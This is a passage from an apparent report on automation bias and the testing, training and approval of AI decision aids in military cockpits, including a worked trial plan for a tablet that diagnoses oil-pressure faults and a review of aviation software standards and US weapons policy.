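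The participants worked on combat tasks other than flying during live air combat manoeuvres, while the researchers simulated an AI agent at the controls. The participants did the tasks both with and without a system designed to help them divide their attention. The researchers recorded where they looked, how they held their heads, how well they did the tasks, their workload and their trust. With the attention system, task performance and trust rose and workload fell. These results are more relevant to fighter pilots than those of a desktop experiment because the motion and g forces were real.

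Higher trust is an improvement only if the automation deserves it. Suppose the autopilot makes a dangerous error in one engagement in 200, and pilots without the attention system notice 60% of these errors. An error then goes unnoticed in one engagement in 500. If the attention system raises the share they notice to 90%, the figure falls to one in 2,000, and pilots are right to trust the two systems together more. If they still notice 60%, safety has not improved, and the extra trust is justified only if they trusted the autopilot too little before. If they notice only 40%, the extra trust is dangerous.

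Better task performance and lower workload are consistent with all three possibilities. A pilot who watches the autopilot less has more time for everything else, and will do well until the autopilot makes a mistake. Smith and Schnell's results therefore show that the system helped pilots with their other tasks, but not whether it helped them supervise the autopilot. To find out, researchers would have to vary the autopilot's reliability and see whether pilots' trust rose and fell with it, and whether pilots caught its errors.

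Pilots could also become complacent about the attention system itself, and miss an error when it fails to prompt them.

### Telling crews to check, and letting them see the aid fail

The simplest training is to tell crews that the aid makes mistakes and that they must verify its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training is still worth trying, because practice with an aid that fails can change how people behave, although they may learn only the particular lesson they practised.

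In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people that an aid can fail with also letting them experience its failures. They trained 24 engineering students to manage a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one for not following instructions. When a fault occurred, an aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed the actions to take. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the rest, it failed to announce two of the ten, and the researchers told them afterwards which faults they had missed.

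The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and then failed to announce the tenth.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had practised with missed alarms also checked the system more often when nothing seemed wrong, requesting about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. Most students who had only been warned were unprepared for the first real failure, but after it they did nearly as well as the others. Practice with missed alarms could let pilots learn the same lesson in a simulator rather than during a real failure in flight.

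The practice did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the alarm could fail, but apparently not that the diagnosis could be wrong. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Instructors therefore need to have crews rehearse a failure of each function. For the tablet, that means at least a fault it doesn't report, a wrong diagnosis, a correct diagnosis with a bad recommendation, and an answer from an out-of-date manual.

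A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed. A reminder to check would not have helped them, but practice interpreting contradictory readings might have.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was the first or second they had seen. The failures affected people more than their experience of the aid working. Planting a few failures therefore seems an easy way to train pilots, but too many could teach them to ignore a good aid.

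Instructors have to plant mistakes in training because a reliable aid may make too few for pilots to practise catching. If an aid is right 95% of the time, a pilot who practises 20 diagnoses has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes. At 99%, the chance is 82%. A course might include four mistakes in 20 cases, as long as the instructor explains afterwards how rare they are in service. With a machine-learned aid, the best examples would be real errors from its tests, since invented ones may be easier to spot. Instructors would also need new examples after an update that changed the aid's weaknesses.

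### Using a second crew member

Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and Skitka found it in pairs of students. A second person may therefore add little protection if both people look at the same answer from the aid.

In a two-seat crew, one person could instead read the gauges when the oil light comes on and say what the readings suggest before the other reads out the tablet's diagnosis. A disagreement would prompt them to look further. This is the same idea as the captain who holds back an opinion, and it takes only a few seconds. The habit would probably be hard to keep up, because the crew may start reading the tablet first if its diagnosis matches the gauges 50 times in a row. Instructors should check for this in recurrent training.

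The procedure would not help when both sources share a fault. If the gauge and the tablet use the same sensor, two people working independently can reach the same wrong answer. The crew also needs a rule for disagreements they can't resolve, such as heading for the nearest suitable runway while they keep investigating.

### Keeping the pilot's own diagnostic skill

A pilot can catch a wrong diagnosis only by knowing roughly what the right one would look like, and an aid that makes most diagnoses leaves the pilot less chance to practise. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) describes an experiment on such skills by Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers switched off successive layers of automation, introduced instrument failures and graded the pilots' performance. The researchers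 also asked the pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about.

The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of where they were once the navigation displays were off. When an airspeed indicator, altimeter or heading indicator failed, they usually noticed that something was wrong but were poor at working out what. Casner compared hand-flying to riding a bicycle, a skill that lasts once learned well, whereas reasoning skills need regular use.

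The experiment does not prove that automation eroded those skills. The researchers tested the pilots only once, so some may never have been good at troubleshooting, and Casner said that pilots don't get much training in how to investigate a failure. The result is worrying for a buyer either way, because a diagnosis aid takes over the task at which these pilots were weakest and gives them even less practice at it.

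The loss could stay hidden for a long time. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and pilots accept 98% of its correct advice and correct half of its wrong advice. They then reach the right answer in 93.2% of cases. If their skills fade and they correct only 30% of the wrong advice, the figure falls to 91.2%, which a squadron might not notice. But their unaided accuracy might have dropped from 90% to 75%, and nobody would find out until the tablet failed or an enemy jammed its data. A squadron should measure how well pilots diagnose faults without the aid, as well as with it.

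Casner's team recommended extra practice in flight or in simulators, and lessons in actively monitoring the automation. Some airlines already encouraged pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally. For a diagnosis aid, the pilot should practice diagnosing faults rather than hand-flying. This means working through faults, including some with misleading symptoms, with the tablet switched off and explaining the reasoning to an instructor.

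Civil flight schools may not have prepared new pilots to catch an aid's mistakes. For *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, Bender and Hayden (2025) interviewed four instructors and seven student pilots, most of them from one aviation university. The instructors knew that students relied too much on automation, so they emphasised manual flying. But they taught automation itself inconsistently, and students had to learn much of it on their own.

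Six of the seven students said they would disconnect the automation and fly by hand if they had trouble with it. That makes sense for a confusing autopilot, but a pilot who switches off a diagnosis aid on a tablet still has the same oil light and no diagnosis. Training for the aid needs to cover what to do after switching it off, such as which gauges to read and how long to spend on them before turning for a runway.

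### Feedback after the flight

Pilots can't calibrate their trust if they never learn whether an aid was right. The US Air Force is planning a tool that could provide some of this feedback for a different task, aerial refuelling. The tool would automatically analyse footage from the tanker's cameras and give the crew a "hot wash", a debriefing straight after the event (Peck, 2026, *US Air Force wants AI to assist aerial refueling*). *US Air Force turns to AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants to use computer vision and heat maps to train KC-46 tanker crews, partly to "mitigate human bias".

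Using AI to review a flight afterwards is much safer than using it to advise the crew during the flight, because the crew has time to question the analysis and watch the footage themselves. A wrong assessment won't cause an immediate collision, but it could teach a bad habit. If the software repeatedly marks a safe approach as too fast, crews may start to fly it too slowly. Instructors can also show automation bias, for example by relying on the score without watching the video. The tool might reduce favouritism by instructors but introduce a consistent error into its assessments of every crew.

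A squadron could apply the same idea to a decision aid. After a flight in which the tablet diagnosed a fault, maintenance staff would find out what had failed. The pilot would then see the tablet's answer, the true cause and a record of the readings available at the time. If the tablet was right but the pilot hadn't checked it, the instructor should still raise the missing check, because the good outcome otherwise rewards a habit of not checking, which will matter when the tablet is wrong.

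## Testing the aid with its crews

Before paying for an aid, a buyer needs to know which of its mistakes crews miss, and the only way to find out is to watch crews use it when it is wrong. Instructors need the same information to train crews to catch those mistakes.

### Five things to measure

A trial needs five measurements: how often the aid is right on its own, how often crews are right without it, and how well crews do with it when it is right, when it is wrong and when it reports nothing. The earlier break-even formula uses the first four. The fifth is needed because crews who catch wrong diagnoses may still miss a fault that the aid doesn't report.

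A trial in which the tablet is always right can't detect complacency, and may even make complacent crews look better. A crew that checks the gauges after every diagnosis and a crew that never checks them will both reach the right answer, and the second will probably be faster. In the formula, *r* is 1 for such a trial, so the result doesn't depend on *w*, the share of wrong advice that crews catch.

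As in training, the team has to plant errors, because the aid may make too few on its own. If 24 pilots each see four diagnoses from an aid that is right 98% of the time, the team can expect about two errors in the whole trial, and has a 14% chance of seeing none. Comparing pilots with and without an assistant, as the Learjet trial did, measures the average benefit. To see how pilots handle the assistant's mistakes, the team has to analyse those cases separately.

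### The Army's study of 17 aviators

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, is one of the few recent studies of how much military pilots use automation. Seventeen active-duty aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications all at once in a desktop simulation. They could automate any of these tasks by switching the automation on themselves or by accepting a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped below a set level.

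Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with the automation set to 70% reliability and two with it set to 90%. They rated their workload during the trials. They filled in a questionnaire about their trust in technology in general before the first trial, and one about their trust in this automation after each trial.

When aviators used the automation for ten percentage points more of the time, their task scores were 1.06 points higher, but their workload was no lower. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the work felt no easier because the aviators kept watching the automation. The researchers recorded eye movements that could help test this explanation, but left them out of the published analysis. The higher scores don't prove that more automation would have helped everyone, because the aviators chose when to use it, and those who were coping well may have had more time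 to switch it on.

The two questionnaires agreed, but neither predicted how much the aviators used the automation. Their use of it depended more on the task. Aviators switched the automation on without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. When they switched the automation on themselves, they tended to leave it on for longer.

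Aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both seemed good enough. That could be a problem. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reports that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. But the Army's automation performed tasks instead of diagnosing faults, and the researchers lowered its reliability by changing how quickly and accurately it responded. The study therefore can't show whether aviators would catch a wrong diagnosis. It also gave complacency little time to develop. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people took about 20 minutes to become worse at catching failures, as long as all four Army trials combined.

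### What 17 people can show

A sample of 17 can reveal a large effect that appears in most people, but it can easily miss a moderate one. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a correlation of 0.45 between people's trust in an aid and how often they followed its advice, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the same correlation held among Army aviators, a simple test on 17 of them would detect it only about 44% of the time. The correlation would have to be about 0.63 to have an 80% chance of being detected. Repeating the trials four times helps somewhat with trust in this particular automation, but not with general trust in technology, which the researchers measured only once.

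Differences between small groups can also mean very little. Only two aviators played video games for 5 to 15 hours a week, and they scored 5.83 points higher than those who played less. Ranes and colleagues rightly advise caution about this result.

However, the case against relying on trust questionnaires is stronger than this one study suggests. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the research and found that, on average, people who trusted automation more were only slightly more likely to depend on it. When researchers made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. Even the correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. People in that experiment followed the aid's advice in 74.6% of trials where it was right and 68% where it was wrong, so they were poor at telling good advice from bad.

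Trust may still matter more for the tablet than it did for the Army's automation. The tablet gives its diagnosis automatically, whereas the Army's aviators had to switch the automation on. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists trust and accuracy among the factors that affect how much people rely on automation that is always present.

### Different meanings of reliance

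Anyone comparing the Army's results with older research has to check how each uses "reliance." *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) illustrates the older usage with a smoke detector. Leaving the building when it sounds is compliance, and staying inside when it is quiet is reliance.

| Term | Army study | Older alarm research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Time with the automation on | Not acting because the aid is silent |
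| Compliance | Switching the automation on after a prompt | Acting because the aid gives a signal |
| Delegation | Switching it on without a prompt | No direct equivalent |

The Army's measure of reliance suits automation that a pilot can switch on and off, but it would not help a buyer evaluate a tablet that runs throughout the flight, because every pilot would score 100%, even those who checked the gauges every minute. For the tablet, a test team should record whether pilots follow its advice, whether they check the advice first, and how often they look at the gauges when it gives no advice.

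### Questionnaires, behaviour, eyes and heart rate

The best-known trust questionnaire, which the Army study also used, is a checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate its 12 statements on a seven-point scale. Some statements are about trust and others are about distrust, such as whether the system is deceptive. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found that it was the most frequently used published questionnaire, but reported evidence that it is less sensitive than some others and biased towards positive answers. Researchers disagree about whether trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, which matters if a test team combines them into a single score.

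A questionnaire interrupts the flight if pilots fill it in during the trial, and depends on their memory if they do it afterwards. It can still help explain behaviour. If pilots ignore good advice, for example, their answers may show whether they doubted the tablet or found it awkward to use.

A busy pilot may follow the tablet without trusting it, so behaviour alone is not a reliable measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues therefore recommend combining behavioural measures with questionnaires. For a safety decision, the behaviour matters more than the reason for it, because a pilot who follows dangerous advice is in the same danger with or without trusting it. The reason still affects whether the remedy is better training or more time.

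Eye tracking can show whether the pilot looked at the oil temperature gauge before accepting "Probable switch fault". Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* and found that people who trusted an automated system's performance more looked at the system less often. They found no such relationship for trust in how the system worked or in its purpose.

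Heart rate and sweating are much weaker measures of trust because they respond to stress and effort, both of which increase during an engine failure. Kohn and colleagues advise against using them as the main measure and consider brain recordings promising but still experimental.

| Measure | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Finding out what pilots think of the aid | Poor guide to what they do |
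| Behaviour | Counting good and bad advice that pilots follow | High workload can look like high trust |
| Eye tracking | Showing which gauges they looked at | Looking is not the same as noticing |
| Bodily signals | Estimating stress or effort | The emergency itself affects them |

In a second Army study from November 2025, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues gave 24 aviators automation that either explained its actions or didn't, and that either took over tasks itself or let the aviator decide. They measured trust by combining a questionnaire with the time aviators left the automation on and the time they spent looking at it. Letting aviators decide improved the combined results on trust, while explanations increased workload without clearly increasing trust. Vogl and colleagues count less monitoring of automated tasks as an improvement, but a buyer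 should accept that only if aviators still catch the automation's errors.

### False alarms and misses

Two aids that are wrong equally often can lead crews to make different mistakes. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (February 2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues asked 68 people to monitor drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. According to Yamani's account, the aid had four versions. One was always right, and the other three were right 70% of the time. Of those three, one tended to give false alarms and another tended to miss collisions.

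In earlier experiments, people may have reacted more to false alarms than to misses simply because false alarms were easier to notice, so the researchers made both equally noticeable. Both kinds of error then reduced trust by about the same amount. But people were less likely to act on warnings from the aid prone to false alarms, and less willing to rely on the absence of a warning from the aid prone to misses.

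A questionnaire would give much the same score to an aid prone to false alarms and one prone to misses, although crews learn to ignore warnings from the first and to keep checking when the second gives no warning. The extra checking takes time, but it may be safer. A buyer needs to plant both false alarms and misses in the tests and count crews' responses to each separately.

These results come from aids that were wrong about 30% of the time, a rate Yamani calls unrealistically high. People notice and remember errors that frequent. An aid that misses one fault in 200 may give crews little reason to keep checking when it gives no alert, so the more cautious behaviour in the drone experiment may not appear in service.

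### What a trial without accidents proves

Suppose 24 pilots each deal with one emergency using the tablet, and none crashes the simulator. If the true chance of a crash in each emergency is *p*, the chance of 24 emergencies without one is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which is 5% when *p* is 11.7%. The trial therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about 12%. A tool that caused a crash in 1 in 20 emergencies would still have a 29% chance of getting through the trial without a crash.

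For *n* trials without a crash, the upper limit is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three, and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered.

| Trials without a crash | Highest crash rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

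Showing that the crash rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a crash. If one crash occurs, it takes about 4,700 trials in total.

The calculation also assumes that the team would notice every harmful outcome. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no harmful events doesn't prove a treatment safe, and advises readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a cockpit trial ends each run when the pilot makes a decision, it may miss a crash that would have followed ten minutes later. If the method detects only half of the harmful outcomes, a true rate of harm as high as 23% is still plausible after 24 clean trials.

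If 24 pilots each flew 125 emergencies, there would be 3,000 trials, but the trials would not be independent. If one pilot in ten habitually follows the tablet without checking, there is an 8% chance that none of the 24 has this habit, however many emergencies they fly. Pilots would also become unusually good at emergencies after the first few dozen.

A more practical method is to measure separately how often the aid gives dangerous advice, how often pilots follow it, and how often following it ends in a crash, then multiply the three rates to get the crash rate caused by the aid. Testers can measure the first by running the aid thousands of times on a computer, without a pilot. They can measure the second with only a few dozen pilots by planting errors in the aid's advice, because every trial then contains dangerous advice. They can measure the third by letting the simulated flights continue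 to a landing or a crash.

### Surprise works only once

In a simulator, researchers can safely make the aid give dangerous advice and put every pilot through exactly the same emergency. But the pilots know that they can't die and that something will probably go wrong.

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 studies, most of them in simulators, to measure how often pilots miss an unexpected but clearly visible event, such as a warning light or an aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 48% of the first such events and 29% of later ones. The gap was larger for events outside the window, at 50% against 23%. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper from the same project, reports the same gap.

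Pilots missed 41% of events inside the cockpit, whether or not the event was the first. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots bring expectations from real flying, where events inside the cockpit are much more common than events outside the window. If so, the first planted gauge failure surprises them less than the first event outside.

The two papers give opposite results on where pilots miss more events. In the first, pilots missed 29% of events outside the window and 39% of those inside the cockpit, while in the second they missed 55% outside and 19% inside. The papers grouped the data differently, so neither is a safe basis for deciding where to put a warning.

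Tests that use obvious errors also overstate how well crews catch mistakes. Hooey and colleagues studied two kinds of mistaken air traffic control instructions, which pilots received only as text. Pilots missed 54% of the impossible instructions, such as an order to climb to an altitude below the aircraft, and 85% of those that were possible but inappropriate, such as an order to turn onto an occupied taxiway. A wrong diagnosis from a tablet will usually be closer to the second kind.

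Each pilot can therefore give only one result from an unexpected error. Most of the students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned missed the first unannounced fault, and most caught the second. Averaging the two results would hide the difference between how a crew performs when it trusts the aid and how it performs just after seeing the aid fail.

The test team should tell pilots that the aid can be wrong, as the manual would, but not when it will be. The errors should come at different points for different pilots, because people in a squadron talk to each other. If possible, the person running the session shouldn't know which flight contains the error, since a change in tone or a long pause can give it away.

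### A test plan for the oil-light tablet

This plan is for the tablet that displayed "Probable switch fault. Continue and monitor" to the pilot of a single-engine jet. It uses the invented figures from the earlier estimate, in which a diagnosis aid prevents 0.28 losses a year but gives dangerous advice on 2% of the 400 faults a year that pilots would have handled correctly alone. The estimate also assumes that one in ten cases where pilots follow the dangerous advice ends in a crash. If they follow a share *f* of that advice, the aid causes 400 × 0.02 × *f* × 0.1 = 0.8*f* losses a year, so it does more harm than good once *f* exceeds 35%.

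The first stage tests the tablet without pilots. The team runs 1,000 faults on the hardware that will fly, with each kind of fault included in proportion to how often it occurs in service. If no more than 12 answers are dangerous, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below 2%. The team should also run extra cases of rare, serious faults and report those results separately. Wrong answers from this stage are good candidates for the planted errors.

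For the second stage, the team recruits 72 ordinary squadron pilots and randomly gives 48 of them the tablet. The other 24 fly the same emergencies without it. Everyone flies eight simulated sorties in each of three sessions, a few weeks apart, with normal radio calls and other aircraft to watch. The sorties with the tablet include these cases:

| What is wrong | What the tablet displays | What the pilot should do |
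|---|---|---|
| Failed switch | "Probable switch fault. Continue and monitor" | Check the gauges and continue |
| Oil leak | "Probable switch fault. Continue and monitor" | Notice the gauges and head for the nearest runway |
| Oil leak, with the warning light also failed | Nothing | Notice the falling pressure and head for the nearest runway |
| Oil leak | "Probable oil leak. Return to base" | Accept the diagnosis but choose a nearer runway |
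| Failed switch | "Probable oil leak. Land as soon as possible" | Check the gauges before diverting |
| Nothing | Nothing | Continue the sortie |

The tablet makes no errors in the first session. The wrong "switch fault" diagnosis comes somewhere between the third and eighth sorties of the second session, so each pilot has seen the tablet be right at least ten times before it. The other three planted errors come in the third session, in a different order for each pilot. Pilots will be more alert by then, so those results will probably be too favourable. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, students learned little about one kind of failure from practising another, so there is some hope that the silent case will still surprise pilots.

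The gauges must show enough for pilots to tell that the tablet's diagnosis is wrong. If most of the pilots without the tablet also fail to recognise the leak, the case is a poor test of automation bias, and the team should replace it before continuing the tests.

The main measure is how many of the 48 pilots follow the first wrong diagnosis and continue towards base. The team also records how long each pilot takes to turn for a runway and how often pilots reject correct advice, and uses an eye tracker to check whether they look at the pressure and temperature gauges. Each simulated flight continues until the aircraft lands or crashes, which tests the assumption of one crash in ten. After each session, pilots fill in a short trust questionnaire and estimate how many of the tablet's next 100 diagnoses will be right. At the end of the trial, the team tells them which errors it planted.

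The tablet passes the second stage if no more than ten of the 48 pilots follow the wrong diagnosis. The team can then be 95% confident that the true share of pilots who would follow it is below 35%. The tablet has a 90% chance of passing if the true share is 15%, but only about a one-in-three chance if it is 25%. At 25%, the tablet would still do slightly more good than harm, so a buyer who wants to accept such an aid needs to test more pilots.

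If the crash assumption holds and the planted error is as hard to catch as real ones, a tablet that passes both stages probably causes crashes in fewer than 0.07% of these faults (2% × 35% × 10%), or about one in 1,400. Testing that rate directly would take about 4,300 emergencies without a crash.

The team should write down the stopping rule before the first flight. The team stops the first stage at the 13th dangerous answer and the second when an 11th pilot follows the wrong diagnosis, because the tablet can no longer pass after that. It must not add pilots after a narrow failure, since repeated attempts would eventually let a bad tool through by chance. If the developer changes the software to fix a problem, both stages start again with pilots who haven't seen the planted errors.

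## Approving the aid and monitoring it in service

After a tablet passes its trial, someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk must still approve it before squadrons can fly with it. That person usually works for the armed forces, which generally certify their own aircraft. Most detailed guidance on machine learning in aircraft comes from civil bodies, so armed forces may use it but don't have to follow it.

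### Who approves a cockpit aid

In the United States, each service has its own airworthiness authority, whose engineers judge new and modified aircraft against a shared handbook of criteria, MIL-HDBK-516. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority regulates all three services. The government created the authority after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, and an inquiry found that the aircraft's written safety case had missed the danger.

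If an aid is wired into the aircraft, engineers examine its power supply, the data it reads and what happens when each part fails. They typically clear a few aircraft for test flights first. An official then accepts the remaining risk, with more serious risks requiring a more senior official. For the oil-light tablet, that official needs to see how often its diagnosis was right and how many pilots followed it when it was wrong.

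A tablet that isn't wired into the aircraft is easier to approve. Civil aviation calls it a portable electronic flight bag. The FAA and EASA let airlines use one without certifying the tablet itself, provided that a software failure would have no more than a minor effect on safety. Military rules vary, but approval of a carried device tends to focus on physical hazards, such as a battery fire, radio interference or injury during an ejection.

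Approving an unconnected tablet as an electronic manual makes sense for charts and manual pages. It doesn't suit software that can tell a pilot to "Continue and monitor" during an oil leak, because that advice is just as dangerous without a data link to the aircraft. The pilot also has to type in the engine readings and may mistype one. The easiest mistake is to approve the tablet as a manual and then let the supplier add diagnosis in an update. The approval should therefore list what the software may do, and any new function should need a new approval.

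### What software assurance asks for

The main civil standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which Europe publishes as ED-12C. Military programmes often use it too. Engineers first carry out a functional hazard assessment to identify what would happen if each function failed. The worst plausible effect determines the assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft, with deaths |
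| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin |
| E | None |

The developer writes requirements, traces them to the code, tests each one and measures how much of the code the tests ran. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

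The tracing step doesn't work for learned models, as the FAA's roadmap explains. The coverage measure is also almost meaningless for them, because the program that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds, and a single test can run every line. Coverage could reach 100% after the team had tested only one engine fault. SAE International's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, covers why developers can't reliably use the existing standards for AI.

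Choosing the level is also harder for an aid that only advises, because pilots may not check its advice. Skitka's students followed 65% of wrong instructions even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. A supplier will probably still argue that a wrong diagnosis is a minor failure because the pilot can check the gauges. EASA takes a sensible approach to a related question, the AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output unverified. A military authority could apply the same test to the cockpit and count only the checking that pilots did in trials.

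### The joint standard for machine learning

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, have had a joint committee working on this problem since 2019. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a draft standard that puts the learned model and the processing of its data inside a defined boundary. The developer works from requirements for performance and data quality inside that boundary, while the usual standards still apply outside it. Once in service, the model counts as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

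The first issue covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only for functions no higher than level C. It leaves out human factors and information security. An LLM assistant doesn't fit this scope easily, since developers usually train one partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. The committee plans to cover that method in a later issue.

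What the level C limit excludes depends on the type of aircraft. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) points out that a catastrophic failure requires level A in a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C in many light aircraft. An armed force that adopts the limit has to decide which scale applies to a single-seat fighter. A diagnosis that could lead a pilot to lose the jet would be too serious for the new standard on the airliner scale, but might qualify on the light-aircraft scale.

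The standard is also late. The slides gave June 2026 as the publication date, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on human factors has the same target date. For now, a supplier can truthfully claim only to follow the draft.

### EASA's levels and what they ask of the crew

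EASA classifies aviation AI by how much it leaves people to do. The examples in this table are military systems, which EASA does not regulate.

| Level | What the AI does | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting engine records after a flight |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | The oil-light tablet |
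| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Air-Guardian |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A drone that completes a mission alone |

The human-factors theme of EASA's framework calls for a clear and workable role for the person, including training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions and what the system should not be used for. For the tablet, recovery is probably the hardest part of that role, because a pilot who can reject the advice at any time may still discover the leak too late to reach a runway.

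None of this was binding law by September 2026. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The comment period closed in March, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not responded to the comments six months later. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also published a draft concept paper that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

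The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and EASA's powers don't normally extend to military aircraft. EASA's questions are still useful to a squadron. The main difficulty is that EASA expects evidence of safe performance within a declared operational domain, and the aircraft may operate outside that domain on the first day of a war.

Borrowed airworthiness rules also don't cover some of the harm that a targeting aid can do. They mostly address danger to the aircraft and the people in it or beneath it, so software that labels a bus as a missile launcher could still meet them.

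### The gap in US weapons policy

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not tools that analyse intelligence, suggest targets or rank courses of action. In their view, these tools shape a decision before a person takes part in it, but escaped scrutiny because officials assumed that the tools preserve human judgement.

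The directive probably leaves a wider gap at headquarters than in the cockpit. Its 2023 text counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it identifies targets and cues them to an operator, so it may cover an aid built into a fighter's weapon system. Planning software that sends the same pilot a list of targets is much further from that definition. The directive is irrelevant to the oil-light tablet, which has nothing to do with the use of force.

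Defenders of the present policy reply that a person still decides and that the law still binds that person. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target, whatever software they use. A broad new rule could also slow harmless tools, such as the software Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe for planning ammunition deliveries to artillery units.

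The evidence on automation bias weakens the argument that a human decision is a safeguard, but does not defeat it. The West Point cadets seldom switched to wrong AI advice, so human review can work, but an officer with 20 seconds for each target may catch far fewer errors. The law requires that officer to verify the target, but it doesn't set how long a review should take or what share of planted errors reviewers should catch, both of which a directive could specify.

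Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, a named person to be accountable for each engagement, and lawyers to review the tools as a means or method of warfare. The target reviews may take less work than they seem to. If each of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran had received three ten-minute reviews over five weeks, the reviews would have taken 6,500 hours, or about 23 people working eight hours a day. They would slow some urgent strikes, but 23 people is a small staff compared with the 2,000 in the 2003 targeting cell.

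### What to record

Approval depends on a forecast of how crews and the aid will behave, and service records show whether the forecast was right. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has recommended safeguards for commanders who use AI decision aids. CSET says commanders should set the time, place and context in which a unit may use the tool. Operators should train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam. Units should renew their certification regularly, and each should have a "responsible AI officer" who records the software's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps. CSET wrote mainly for headquarters, and in a small squadron the flight safety officer would probably take on the AI officer's role.

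Each record needs to include the sensor readings the aid received, the versions of the software and manuals, the advice, the pilot's response and, later, what maintenance staff found. An engineer can't reproduce an error without the readings. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want each tool to keep a readable trace of its reasoning. That could help an investigator, but an LLM's account of its reasoning can mislead, so the trace can't replace the readings.

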